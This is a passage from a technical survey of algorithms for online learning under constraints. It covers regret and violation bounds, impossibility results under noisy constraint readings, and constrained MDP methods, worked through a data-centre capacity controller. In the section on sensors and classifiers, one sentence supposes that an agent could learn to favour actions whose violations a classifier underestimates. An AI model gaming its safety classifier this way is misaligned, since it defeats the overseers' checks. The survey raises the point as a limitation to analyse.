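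For a fixed constraint, the total violation stays bounded because the loss relative to x* is never below −GD. The proof first shows that, in each round, this relative loss plus the weighted violation is at most a small error plus a term that measures progress towards x*. A negative relative loss can therefore leave room for extra weighted violation, but at most GD. Dividing by the weight, t^(1+ε), reduces this to at most GD/t^(1+ε) in round t. These amounts sum to less than GD(1 + 1/ε) however long the run lasts, and the other terms also have bounded sums. With D and all slopes equal to 1 and ε = 0.1, the full bound on hard violation is 13, and regret is still of order √T.

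One step of this proof fails when the constraint changes between rounds. The inequality limits g_t(x_{t+1}), the amount by which the new action violates the old constraint, but the actual violation in round t was g_t(x_t). For a fixed constraint, the sums of these two quantities differ only by a shift of one round. For a changing constraint, the proof must also account for the distance between successive actions, which raises the bound to order T^(3/4). With the same constants and a million rounds, the bound is about 577,000. This is a weak guarantee, because a learner that broke the constraint as badly as possible in every round would reach only a million.

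RECOO did far better than this in Guo and colleagues' own simulations. With fixed constraints and 5,000 rounds, its average hard violation was 0.05, compared with 0.16 and 0.23 for two earlier algorithms and 981 for Yuan and Lamperski's algorithm. With new constraints drawn each round, its violation was 713, compared with 1,684 for a competing method, and its total loss was slightly lower.

### One loss for both goals

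Abhishek Sinha and Rahul Vaze obtained the √T·log T bound in 2024. It holds for arbitrary constraints, with √T regret. They combined the loss and the constraint into a surrogate loss and ran ordinary gradient descent on it. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2025) extends the method to runs whose length T is unknown. The argument is simpler when T is known.

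First divide every loss and every positive part [g_t(x)]₊ by 2GD, so that no scaled loss varies by more than ½. Let Q(t) be the total scaled violation up to and including round t. The surrogate loss is

s_t(x) = f_t(x) + λe^(λQ(t))·[g_t(x)]₊,

so the weight on the constraint grows exponentially with past violation. This weight is the slope of the function Φ(Q) = e^(λQ) − 1 at the current total. Because Φ is convex, its rise in round t is at most the weight times the new violation:

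Φ(Q(t)) − Φ(Q(t−1)) ≤ λe^(λQ(t))·[g_t(x_t)]₊.

The benchmark x* satisfies the constraint in every round, so its surrogate loss is just its ordinary loss. Adding the regret in each round to both sides and summing gives

Φ(Q(T)) + Regret ≤ regret on the surrogate.

The regret of gradient descent depends on the slopes it encounters. With suitable step sizes, the surrogate regret is at most √T plus the square root of the sum of squared weights. Each weight equals λ[Φ(Q(t)) + 1], and weights never fall, so the last one is the largest. The surrogate regret is therefore at most √T + λ√T·[Φ(Q(T)) + 1]. Choosing λ = 1/(2√T) makes the Φ term on the right half the size of the one on the left, and subtracting it leaves

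Regret + ½Φ(Q(T)) ≤ √T + ½.

Both guarantees follow from this line. Φ is never negative, so regret is at most √T + ½. Regret is also never below −T/2, because no scaled loss varies by more than ½. Hence Φ(Q(T)) is at most T + 2√T + 1, and taking logarithms gives

Q(T) ≤ 2√T·ln(T + 2√T + 2).

In the original units, regret over a million rounds is at most about 2,000·GD and hard violation is at most about 55,000·GD. GD is also the largest violation possible in one round, so the second bound allows the equivalent of about 55,000 worst-case rounds.

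The exponential makes the subtraction possible because its slope is proportional to its value. If we instead use the square of the violation, as in the drift argument for queues, and scale it to keep regret at order √T, the same steps give a weaker bound on violation, of order T^(3/4).

A drawback is that the weight starts very low. In a run of a million rounds, λ is 0.0005, and the constraint counts for less than the loss until the violation reaches about 30,000·GD. According to *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026), the algorithm's violation does grow like √T·log T on at least one input with a one-dimensional action, so the weakness is in the algorithm as well as the proof.

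Like POND's settings, Sinha and Vaze's λ depends on the run length T, so their violation bound after a few rounds is already about the size expected for the whole run. The usual workaround is to guess T and restart with a longer guess when time runs out, but this discards what the agent has learnt. Sarkar and Sinha instead let λ shrink over time and scale up the recorded violation to compensate. Their bound holds at every round t and is of order √t, apart from logarithmic factors. Those factors are large, and with the constants in their proof, the bound exceeds the worst violation any learner could commit for about the first four million rounds.

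### Random constraints without a safety margin

The surrogate argument required x* to satisfy every constraint. When hourly prices are random, a benchmark that satisfies the constraint only on average is fairer. The classical queue can handle this benchmark, but its √T bound on violation requires the Slater condition.

*Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* combines the exponential weight with a signed running total, so that rounds below the constraint limit again offset rounds above it. Because the weight depends only on earlier rounds, its product with the benchmark's constraint value is zero or less on average. But the total can now fall, and the weight with it, so the last weight need not be the largest.

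The algorithm handles this by subtracting an extra amount from the running total each round. These amounts, multiplied by the weights, add up to enough to offset the additional regret caused by the constraint's slopes. The argument does not rely on a margin to pull the total down. The expected regret is of order √T and the expected terminal violation is of order √T·log T, and similar bounds hold with high probability. A modified version covers arbitrary constraints and hard violation, but only against the every-round benchmark.

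### Projecting onto every constraint seen so far

The surrogate method records the learner's total constraint violation but not which actions caused it. In 2025, Vaze and Sinha proposed keeping the constraints themselves. Let S_t be the set of actions that satisfy all the constraints revealed up to round t. After each round, the learner takes a gradient step and projects the result onto S_t. Every S_t contains x*, so the usual distance argument still gives √T regret.

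Each new constraint can only shrink the set, so S_t lies inside S_{t−1}. The learner's action x_t lies in S_{t−1}, and the violation in round t is at most G times the distance from x_t to S_t. To bound the hard violation, it is therefore enough to bound the sum of these distances. If the same constraint appears again, it causes no further violation.

With one region, S_t is an interval of permitted capacities. If a new constraint leaves x_t at a distance of 0.1 from the permitted interval, it must have removed a length of at least 0.1 from that interval. The total length removed can't exceed D, so the total hard violation is at most GD, however many rounds there are. No such simple argument works for two regions, because a constraint can cut off a corner without making the set much narrower.

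Balasundaram and colleagues proved that in two dimensions an algorithm can have √T regret and a worst-case hard violation of lower order than √T. Their proof tracks both the area and the perimeter of the set. Many researchers had believed this was impossible in two or more dimensions.

Suppose the new set S_t lies at distance p from x_t. Draw a line through the nearest point of S_t, at right angles to the direction from x_t. All of S_t lies on the far side of the line. Let w be the length of the part of the line inside the old set. The old set contains x_t and both ends of this piece, so by convexity it contains the triangle they form. The new set contains none of the triangle's interior, so

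- the area falls by at least pw/2, the area of the triangle;
- the perimeter falls by at least √(p² + w²/4) − w/2, because the boundary no longer has to extend out to x_t and back.

The shape of the cut determines whether the decrease in perimeter or in area matters. If p = 0.1 and w = 0.01, the cut removes a thin spike, and the perimeter falls by at least 0.095. If p = 0.01 and w = 1, the cut is wide and shallow, so the perimeter may fall by only 0.0001, but the area falls by at least 0.005. Vaze and Sinha's original analysis couldn't control wide, shallow cuts because it used only the average width of the set, which in two dimensions is the perimeter divided by π.

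One way to combine the two facts is to treat narrow and wide cuts separately. For a narrow cut, where w is at most p, the perimeter falls by at least 0.62p. The perimeter starts at no more than πD, so the distances for all narrow cuts add up to about 5D at most. For a wide cut, where w is larger than p, the perimeter falls by at least p²/(1.62w). Multiplying this by the loss of area cancels w and leaves at least p³/3.24, so p is at most a constant times the cube root of the product of the two losses. Because the total losses of area and perimeter are both limited, Hölder's inequality (a standard bound on sums of products) shows that the distances add up to at most a constant times D·T^(1/3).

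Balasundaram and colleagues state the result as

hard violation ≤ 4GD·T^(1/3).

For T = 1,000,000, the cube root is 100 and the bound is 400·GD. The surrogate method guarantees only 55,000·GD over the same run.

A serious practical weakness of projecting onto all past constraints is that the learner never relaxes one. If the price of full capacity rises to 3.00 for a single hour, the controller can never again use more than a quarter of its capacity in that region. The regret bound doesn't include this loss, because the benchmark x* must also satisfy that hour's constraint. If no action satisfies every constraint seen so far, the set is empty and the projection doesn't exist. The projection may also become harder to compute. Balasundaram and colleagues count one projection per round onto the original action set, but the algorithm projects onto the intersection, which may take more and more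 inequalities to describe.

### More than two dimensions

A geometric property called self-contraction helps explain what happens in higher dimensions. *Ubiquitous algorithms in convex optimization generate self-contracted sequences* (2020) defines a sequence of points as self-contracted if, for any three points taken in order, the second is at least as close to the third as the first is. In a space with finitely many dimensions, a bounded self-contracted path has finite length.

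If the learner only projected and took no gradient steps, it would never move farther from any of its later positions. This is because every later point lies inside the current set, and projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside it. The total distance moved, and therefore the hard violation, would then stay bounded however many constraints arrived. Gradient steps break this argument because they can move the learner away from its later positions. Their lengths shrink like D/√t and add up to order D√T.

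Sarkar and Sinha proved in 2026 that the violation with gradient steps is of order √T in any dimension, according to *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, July 2026). For a d-dimensional action, Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze construct losses and constraints on which the same algorithm's hard violation is at least of order T^((d−1)/(2d)).

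In two dimensions, the construction starts with a disc of radius R as the permitted set. The adversary uses about √T rings, whose radii shrink from R to R/2, and marks about T^(1/4) points on each. When the learner reaches a marked point, the adversary adds a constraint that cuts off that point but no other marked point on the ring. It then chooses losses that lead the learner to the next point. With a million rounds, and leaving out constants, there are 1,000 rings with about 32 points each, and the learner has about 32 rounds to move from one point to the next. Each cut is R/2,000 deep, so the 32,000 cuts add up to a violation of about 16·GR.

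The result disproves a conjecture the same three researchers made in March, that the algorithm's violation in two dimensions stays below a constant. The table gives the growth rates for T = 1,000,000, omitting constant factors.

| Dimensions | Lower bound for this algorithm | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 501 | 1,000 |

For a controller with ten regions, projecting onto past constraints can therefore do little better than √T in the worst case. Another algorithm might do better, and the next section covers the limits that apply to every algorithm.

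### Constraints that move slowly

Real constraints rarely change in the way an adversary would choose. In *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied constraints that drift slowly, repeat in cycles or switch only a few times. They assume that one action meets every constraint with a margin. If the constraint switches K times over T rounds, they bound the hard violation at order √(KT). If it drifts by at most δ per round, they give the improved rate as √(Tδ), but their comparison with other algorithms adds a second term, Tδ, which is larger once the total drift Tδ exceeds 1. With a million rounds and δ = 0.001, the two terms are about 32 and 1,000. In their own tests on real data, their algorithm reduced violation by up to 53%.

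Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, use slow drift to guarantee zero violation in every round. The learner must know a safe first action, and no constraint value may change by more than δ from one round to the next. Each round must also have some action that satisfies the constraint with a fixed positive margin, though the learner needn't know it. In the simplest version, the learner takes the last loss and the last constraint and finds

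the x that minimises f_{t−1}(x), subject to g_{t−1}(x) + δ ≤ 0.

The safety proof is one line. The constraint value can rise by at most δ before the learner acts, so

g_t(x_t) ≤ g_{t−1}(x_t) + δ ≤ 0.

Suppose the controller has one region, with capacity x between 0 and 1. The bill is the price times x, the limit on the bill is 0.75, and the loss is (1 − x)². The price changes by at most 0.01 per hour, so δ = 0.01. The operator knows that the price never exceeds 1.50, so half capacity is a safe start. If the last price was 1.00, the ordinary constraint would allow a capacity of 0.75. If the price then rose to 1.01, the bill would be 0.7575, which is over the limit. The tightened constraint allows a capacity of 0.74, and the bill at the higher price is 0.7474.

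Even at a steady price of 1.00, the tightening raises the hourly loss from 0.25² = 0.0625, for the best safe action, to 0.26² = 0.0676. The difference of 0.0051 an hour adds up to about 3.7 over the month and 5,100 over a million hours. If δ stays fixed, regret grows in proportion to T.

Hamoud and colleagues compare their learner with the best action in each round, a harder benchmark than a single fixed action. When the losses are strongly convex (curved by at least a fixed amount everywhere, as (1 − x)² is), their regret bound is of order √((V + δT)·T), where V is the total change in the losses over the run. If the losses don't change, this is √δ·T, or 100,000 before constants for δ = 0.01 and a million rounds. To reduce it to √T, δ would have to be one millionth, so that the constraint moved by no more than 1 over the entire run. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the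 bound for the simple version is of order (V + δT)^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

Solving a constrained problem in every round can take a lot of computation, so Hamoud and colleagues also give a lighter version that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier. If the current multiplier would break the most recent constraint, tightened by δ, the algorithm raises the multiplier with a large step. Otherwise it lowers it with a small step. The next action could be unsafe if the multiplier rose slowly, as the queue-based multiplier does, or fell so fast that it overshot. With strongly convex losses, this version has the same safety guarantee and the same order of regret as the original. For other convex losses, its regret bound weakens to order (V + δT)^(1/7)·T^(6/7).

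Both versions depend on the operator choosing a δ that changes in the constraint never exceed. If the electricity price jumped from 1.00 to 1.10 in an hour, the bill for the controller running at 0.74 would be 0.814. A larger δ would cover the jump but worsen performance in every hour when the price is steady, and the margin available in each round limits how large δ can be.

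## What no algorithm can guarantee

The guarantees described so far rely on things a real agent may not have, such as a known safe first action or exact readings of the constraint. Impossibility proofs show which of these assumptions any algorithm would need for such guarantees. Most of these proofs describe two situations that look the same to the agent when it has to act but call for different actions, so whatever the agent does, it does badly in at least one of them.

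### Safe starts and sudden changes

Suppose the data-centre controller sets the capacity x of one region, between 0 and 1. In one situation, power is so expensive that x must be at most 1/4. In the other, a service contract requires x to be at least 3/4. No x meets both limits, so a controller that doesn't know which one applies in the first hour can't guarantee a safe choice. Even if it chooses at random, the chance of a breach is at least one half in at least one of the two situations. An agent can therefore guarantee a safe first round only if it knows a safe first action, as Hamoud and colleagues assume it does.

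The same argument applies in every later round if the constraint can jump without warning. Even after a thousand hours under the first limit, the controller cannot predict whether the second will apply in the next hour. Suppose the constraint function each hour is x − 1/4 or 3/4 − x, chosen by a fair coin flip. Their average is 1/4 for every x, so the expected total violation over a 720-hour month is 180, even if slack in some hours offsets violations in others. This is one reason most theorems for arbitrary constraints assume that some fixed action satisfies all of them.

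Even under that assumption, sudden changes can force a choice between violating the constraint and incurring high regret. Suppose zero capacity is known to be always safe, but the upper limit on x could drop from 1 to 0 in any hour. Only x = 0 is then certain to be safe, so a controller that must never violate the limit has to choose it every hour. If the limit never drops, the best fixed action is full capacity, and the controller's regret grows in proportion to T. To avoid violations in every round and keep regret low, the agent needs some advance information about how far the constraint can move, such as Hamoud and colleagues' limit on the change per round.

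### When the benchmark can borrow from the future

Even an agent that is allowed some violation can't be guaranteed to match every benchmark. In *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved that regret and violation can't always both grow more slowly than the number of rounds when the benchmark only has to satisfy the constraints on average over the run.

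A small example shows the difficulty. For the first 360 hours of a month, capacity x costs x and reduces the loss by x, and there is no allowance. For the other 360 hours, capacity costs nothing and has no effect on the loss. The operator may or may not receive a rebate of 1 per hour in the second half. Let S be the total capacity the controller uses in the first half. Without the rebate, its terminal violation is S. With the rebate, the operator would have been able to cover full capacity, so the regret is 360 − S. The violation and the regret add up to 360, so one of them is at least 180, or a quarter of T.

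Seeing each hour's price before acting wouldn't help, because the first 360 hours are identical in both futures. *Lazy Lagrangians with Predictions for Online Learning* (2022) proves in general that the impossibility holds even when the learner knows the current loss and constraint before it acts. One proof in *Constrained Gradient Equilibrium* (2026) also uses two sequences that match for the first half of the run.

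Mannor and colleagues construct a repeated game in which an opponent makes each round low-demand or high-demand, and the agent can run or hold back. Running always earns 1, but it uses 1 less than the budget allows in a low-demand round and 1 more in a high-demand round. Holding back always uses 1 less than the budget allows, but it earns 0 in a low-demand round and −1 in a high-demand round. If half the rounds are high-demand, an agent that always runs earns 1 per round and uses exactly its budget on average.

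The opponent plays expensive rounds as long as the agent has been running in more than three quarters of all rounds so far. An agent that stays above three quarters overspends by at least half a unit per round on average, so it must eventually hold back more. Once its share falls to three quarters or below, the opponent plays an equal number of cheap rounds. Half of all rounds have then been expensive, and the benchmark has earned 1 in every round. But the agent held back in at least a quarter of the rounds before the switch, or at least an eighth of all rounds, so it has averaged at most 7/8. The opponent then repeats the cycle, and the shortfall of at least 1/8 per round keeps recurring.

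Mannor and colleagues also showed that if a fraction q of the rounds in this game is expensive, an agent can guarantee an average reward of 1 − q while meeting the constraint in the long run, and no agent can guarantee more. At q = 1/2, that is half of what the benchmark earns. The problem disappears if the cost depends only on the agent's action, or if it depends only on the environment and the constraint can always be met.

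Later researchers weakened the benchmark. According to Sarkar and Sinha, the negative result led most of them to require a benchmark that satisfies the constraints in every round. In the rebate example, that benchmark must use zero capacity in the first half, so the controller can easily match it. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) requires the benchmark to meet the budget over shorter windows instead of the whole run.

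A third approach keeps the average benchmark but guarantees only a share of its reward. If some strategy meets every round's constraint with a margin ρ, the best known algorithms guarantee a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the optimal reward, according to *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026). *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (2024) proves that no algorithm with sublinear violation can guarantee a larger share. For the data centre's margin of 0.10, the share is 1/11, or about 9%, so an operator would learn very little from the guarantee.

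### Noise that looks like a moving limit

In both of those results, the agent may see the constraint exactly. Aggarwal asks what happens when each reading contains an error that averages zero. He uses the every-round benchmark, so the result of Mannor and colleagues doesn't apply. His two situations, for capacity x between 0 and 1 and loss −x, are:

- The limit is always x ≤ 1/2, but the meter reads too high or too low by θ, with equal probability.
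- The meter is exact, but the limit itself moves up or down by θ in each round, with equal probability.

In both situations, the reading is x − 1/2 plus or minus θ, and the gradients are the same. The readings therefore have the same distribution, and so do the actions of any algorithm that relies on them. Collecting more data can't tell the two situations apart. A robot that measures its distance to a person has a similar problem when the reading fluctuates, because either the sensor or the person could be the cause.

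Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so that θ = 0.5, and the agent takes action x in each of 10,000 rounds. With a noisy meter, the best safe action is 1/2, so the regret per round is 1/2 − x. With a moving limit, the constraint is x ≤ 0 in half the rounds and x ≤ 1 in the rest, so the expected hard violation per round is x/2. Over all the rounds, the regret with the noisy meter plus twice the expected hard violation with the moving limit is always 5,000, so either the regret or the violation must be at least a third of that.

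| Capacity in every round | Regret if the meter is noisy | Hard violation if the limit moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1,667 | 1,667 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 2,500 |

The bound is linear in T, so a longer run doesn't improve the average. The bound shrinks as the noise decreases, and is 167 at a standard deviation of 0.05.

Savings still offset overspends when the limit moves. If the controller always plays 1/2, each round is equally likely to be 0.5 over or 0.5 under the limit. The hard violation then averages 2,500, but the terminal violation is only about 20 and the budget violation about 63.

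### When the agent knows how noisy its sensor is

An engineer can often measure a sensor's noise before deployment. With enough readings, an agent that knows the noise distribution can then tell a noisy sensor from a moving limit, because a moving limit makes the readings vary more than the noise alone would. But Aggarwal proves that knowing the distribution helps little over long runs when the noise is Gaussian (bell-curve).

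In his simplest pair of cases, the limit either stays at 1/2 or moves up and down by a small amount s. With noise of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, he takes s to be about 0.032. The movement raises the variance of the readings from 0.250 to 0.251, but an estimate of the variance from 10,000 readings has a standard error of about 0.0035. The agent therefore can't reliably detect the movement, even though it would lower the safe limit by 0.032.

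A cautious designer would want to know the lowest value the limit ever takes. That depends on the largest shift, which Gaussian noise blurs. Aggarwal constructs further pairs of shift distributions that have the same mean, the same variance and as many equal higher moments as he chooses, but different largest values. Each distribution gives its largest value a probability of at least one third, so the difference matters often. With these pairs he proves that the larger of regret and hard violation must be at least of order

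T·(log log T / log T)².

In the worst case, either regret or hard violation must grow almost as fast as T, the number of rounds. For example, no algorithm can guarantee that both stay within order T^0.99, although slower-than-linear growth remains possible.

For 10,000 rounds, the constants in his theorem give a bound of only about 2. Applying one of the proof's lemmas directly to the simplest pair gives about 40, still below the √T of 100. At a million rounds, the same calculation gives about 1,260, compared with a √T of 1,000. Knowing the noise distribution could therefore help substantially in practice in shorter runs, even though it doesn't restore the √T rates. The theorem doesn't establish whether an algorithm can achieve that improvement.

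### A total can still be controlled

For budget violation, Aggarwal gives upper and lower bounds that grow at the same rate. The lower bound again compares two constraints with the same slope: ρ(x − 1), which permits full capacity, and ρx, which permits none. Their values differ by ρ at every action, so the agent must determine from noisy readings whether an average is 0 or −ρ.

With noise of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, Aggarwal sets ρ to about 0.0076. The standard error of the average reading is still 0.005 after the last round, so the agent may never be sure which of the two constraints applies. Under one of them, regret or budget violation must reach about 38. In general, an algorithm that always keeps regret to order √T must allow a budget violation of order √(T log T) in some cases.

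Aiming for a smaller violation can greatly increase regret. If an algorithm keeps its expected budget violation to 50 in every case, this bound allows regret as low as 46. If it keeps the violation to 25, its regret is at least 920 in some case. More generally, a budget violation of order √T forces regret to grow in proportion to T.

Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, reaches √T expected regret and √(T log T) expected budget violation. It keeps a running balance Q of the overspend it has observed:

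Q_t = max(Q_{t−1} + reading − r_t, 0).

It then takes a gradient step on the loss plus a weighted constraint, with the weight

w_t = α(e^{αQ_{t−1}} − 1), where α is of order √(log T / T).

The weight is zero when the balance is zero and rises exponentially as the balance grows. The algorithm projects only onto the original action set, so each step is easy to compute.

The balance uses signed readings so that positive and negative errors largely cancel. The hard-violation algorithm in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* adds up the positive parts of exact values, which would overstate violations if the readings were noisy. If the true value is exactly zero and the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive part of a reading averages 0.2. Over 10,000 rounds, the sum would reach about 2,000 even though there was no violation.

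LEDGER also clips extreme readings so that a single large error can't dominate the balance. It fixes each round's weight before the new reading arrives because an error in that reading might be related to an error in the measured gradient. The small deduction r_t compensates for the bias from clipping and for taking smaller steps when the weight is high.

As in the proof for Sinha and Vaze's surrogate loss, a single inequality limits both the regret and an exponential function of the balance. It keeps the expected size of Q to order (log T)/α, which is √(T log T). Aggarwal then converts this bound on the observed balance into one on the true overspend:

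budget violation ≤ largest Q + all deductions r_t + amounts lost by clipping + 2 × largest accumulated reading error.

Errors that average zero mostly offset each other, so the accumulated error is only of order √T. The deductions add up to order √(T log T), and the clipped amounts add up to at most the same order.

The proof doesn't require the Slater condition, and it holds even if the adversary reacts to the agent's actions. But the constants in the bound are large. With noise of 0.5 and all the slopes and distances equal to 1, LEDGER's guarantee limits the budget violation over 10,000 rounds to about 9,890, when the worst possible is 10,000. Over a million rounds, the limit falls to about 11% of the worst possible. The lower bound for a million rounds is about 465, so the best achievable guarantee could be hundreds of times smaller than LEDGER's.

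### What this means for sensors and classifiers

An agent that measures its constraint with a noisy sensor can still have a guarantee on total energy use or spending. Without more information, though, it can't keep its regret low and also have a comparable guarantee on the sum of its separate breaches. A guarantee on the total may be enough for a battery, but not for a robot that has to keep its distance from people.

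Sampled estimates fit Aggarwal's assumptions fairly well, because the violation rate measured from a random sample of an agent's outputs is noisy but correct on average. A classifier, a trained model that scores each action as acceptable or not, is a harder case. LEDGER's guarantee requires errors to average zero for every action the agent might take. If a classifier underestimates violations by 0.01 per round on average, the true total can exceed the total the algorithm controls by 100 over 10,000 rounds, and the excess keeps growing. This could get worse if the agent learns to prefer actions whose violations the classifier underestimates.

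Some kinds of extra information escape the negative results, and others don't help:

- Exact constraint values remove all of Aggarwal's lower bounds. The methods of the previous section then control hard violation, provided some action satisfies every constraint.
- Noise with a known upper limit may help if the agent also knows its distribution. The most extreme readings can then reveal how far the real limit moves, so Aggarwal's Gaussian argument no longer applies. He doesn't give an algorithm that exploits this.
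- A fixed constraint, together with a known action that satisfies it with room to spare, allows much stronger guarantees. The agent can start from that action, average repeated readings and expand its estimated safe set cautiously. Aggarwal cites several methods that avoid violations with high probability in this way.
- A known safe action with no margin isn't enough. Zero capacity is safe in all of Aggarwal's examples, and his Gaussian bounds still hold if the agent knows this, along with the loss and the exact slope of the constraint.

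A designer can also change what counts as a violation. Stradi and colleagues measure violation as the positive part of the *average* constraint at the agent's chosen mix of actions, before random variation. By that measure, playing 1/2 has zero violation in both of Aggarwal's first two situations. Stradi and colleagues prove that regret and this kind of violation can both be of order √T + C, where C is the total distance of the average constraints from a fixed reference. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole constraint after each round and that some strategy satisfies the average constraints with a margin. But if the limit actually moves, half the rounds at x = 1/2 still exceed it by 0.5. The measure is therefore reasonable for costs that average out but would be misleading for a limit that protects people.

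## Proofs for agents whose actions change their future state

All the proofs so far assume that an action affects only the round in which the agent takes it. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), an action can also affect later rounds, as when work left undone in the morning makes the afternoon harder. The constraint therefore applies to a policy's expected cost over a whole episode, such as one day.

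Suppose a controller sets a data centre's capacity twice a day. In the morning, full capacity costs 1 and guarantees a clear afternoon. Lean capacity costs nothing but leaves a backlog half the time. A clear afternoon earns a reward of 1 at no further cost. If there is a backlog, the controller can stay lean and earn nothing, or run at full capacity, which costs 1 and earns 0.4 because the work is late. The expected cost must not exceed 0.75 a day.

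A controller that looked only one step ahead would run lean every morning, because full capacity brings no reward until the afternoon. If it then ran at full capacity after every backlog, it would earn 0.7 a day on average. The best policy runs at full capacity with probability 3/4 each morning and stays lean after a backlog, earning 0.875 at a cost of exactly 0.75.

The proofs in this section assume that each episode has a fixed number of steps, H, and that the next episode starts afresh. These assumptions fit a data centre that always clears its backlog overnight, but not one that carries the backlog into the next day.

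### Turning a policy into a linear programme

Let f be the probability of full capacity in the morning, and p the probability of full capacity after a backlog. The expected cost is f + ½(1 − f)p. The formula multiplies two unknowns, f and p, so the set of policies that meet the limit may not be convex, and the earlier proofs don't apply directly.

An occupancy measure avoids the product by recording how often each state and action occur together. Let b be the probability that a day has a backlog and the controller responds with full capacity. The problem becomes:

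maximise ½ + ½f + 0.4b, subject to f + b ≤ 0.75 and 0 ≤ b ≤ ½(1 − f).

The last condition holds because only half of the lean mornings lead to a backlog. Every expression is now linear, so standard software can solve the problem exactly. The solution is f = 0.75 and b = 0.

In general, the unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of state, action and next state at each step. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, list three conditions for these probabilities to be valid. They must add up to 1 at each step, the probability of entering a state must equal the probability of acting in it, and the transition probabilities they imply must match the real ones. Dividing the probability of a state and action together by the probability of the state then gives the policy.

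If the agent knew the transition probabilities, a policy would be a point in a known convex set, and much of the previous theory would carry over. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies an exponential weight, like the one in Sinha and Vaze's surrogate loss, to occupancy measures. The algorithm's regret is normally of order √T over T episodes, but it falls to a constant if a perfect simulator supplies the transitions and the reward function never changes.

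### Optimism, pessimism and a price

A real agent must estimate the transitions from its own visits, and it can only visit states that its policies reach. After n visits to a state and action, the estimation error is typically of order 1/√n. The standard way to encourage exploration is optimism, which adds a bonus to the reward, as POND also does. Here the bonus is about the size of the error, so it shrinks with each visit. The bonuses over N visits add up to at most about 2√N, which produces the √T in most of these regret bounds.

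To stay safe, an agent estimates costs pessimistically by adding the error to the estimated cost, so that the true cost is unlikely to be higher than the total. But an agent with no data would then assign every policy the highest possible cost and might have no policy it could run. An agent that doesn't know a safe policy therefore usually starts with low cost estimates, and may compensate by tightening the cost limit.

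Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, use this approach. In each episode, their algorithm takes these steps:

1. Estimate the transitions from past visits, updating the estimates only when the visits to some state and action have doubled.
2. Raise each reward by a bonus, lower each cost by a bonus, and reduce the limit by a fixed amount.
3. Find the policy with the highest estimated reward minus λ times cost, working backwards from the last step.
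4. Raise the multiplier λ if that policy's estimated cost exceeds the reduced limit, and lower it otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then run a random mixture of the resulting policies for one episode.

They also show that if the final policy may exceed the limit by a small amount, the number of episodes needed is of the same order as without any constraint. If the final policy may not exceed the limit at all, their bound on the number of episodes is larger by a factor of H² divided by the square of the Slater margin, where H is the number of steps per episode. With 24 steps and a margin of 2.4 per episode, that factor is 100. In both cases, the agent may exceed the limit while it is learning.

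### Triple-Q

Storing and solving a model of every transition takes a lot of memory and computation. In 2021, *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* introduced Triple-Q, which needs neither a model nor a simulator. It was the first such method to achieve regret that grows more slowly than T with zero violation over long enough runs. Triple-Q keeps two tables and a virtual queue. For each step, state and action, one table estimates the remaining reward in the episode and the other estimates the remaining "utility". An episode's total utility must reach a required minimum on average. A spending limit fits this form if utility is defined as the money left unspent.

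Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, extended Triple-Q to environments that change. At each step, their version picks the action with the highest value of

estimated reward + (Z/η) × estimated utility,

where Z is the queue length and η a constant, so Z/η acts as a price. After seeing the result, it moves the reward table entry part of the way towards

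reward received + estimated reward from the next state + bonus,

and updates the utility table in the same way. Both tables start at H, the highest value possible, so the algorithm is optimistic about utility as well as reward.

The queue changes much more slowly. The algorithm divides the run into frames of many episodes and updates the queue once at the end of each frame:

Z ← max(Z + required utility + ε − average estimated utility in the frame, 0).

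The small tightening ε offsets the optimism in the utility table. The queue stays fixed within each frame, so the tables have time to settle before it changes. Over a million episodes, each frame lasts about 4,000 episodes and the queue changes about 250 times.

At the end of each frame, the algorithm also resets both tables to H, which discards outdated experience. The right frame length depends on the variation budget, which is the total change in rewards, utilities and transition probabilities over the run. If the budget rises from 1 to 8, frames become a quarter as long and the regret bound doubles. The bound grows like T^(4/5). Ignoring constants, that is about 63,000 over a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √T. If the agent doesn't know the variation budget, a second learning algorithm chooses the frame length, and the bound rises to order T^(8/9).

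*Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) points out that the original Triple-Q needs only the numbers of states, actions, steps and episodes as inputs. That makes it easy to set up, but for two states, two actions, two steps and a Slater margin of 1, the theorem of Wei and colleagues requires more than 10^42 episodes to guarantee zero violation. In a run of a million episodes, their formula sets ε at about 690,000, although the utility of an episode can't exceed 2. An operator would have to choose a much smaller ε, which the theorem doesn't cover.

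The violation in this theorem is also the expected total over all episodes, so cautious episodes can cancel unsafe ones.

### Why the price oscillates

Cancelling matters in practice because algorithms that subtract a weighted cost from the reward tend to alternate between exceeding the limit and being too cautious. In the two-decision example, a weight of λ gives a score of 1 − λ for full capacity every morning and 0.5 for staying lean all day. The controller runs at full capacity while λ is below 0.5 and stays lean while λ is above it. At exactly 0.5 the scores are equal, so maximizing the score doesn't lead the controller to choose full capacity on three mornings out of four.

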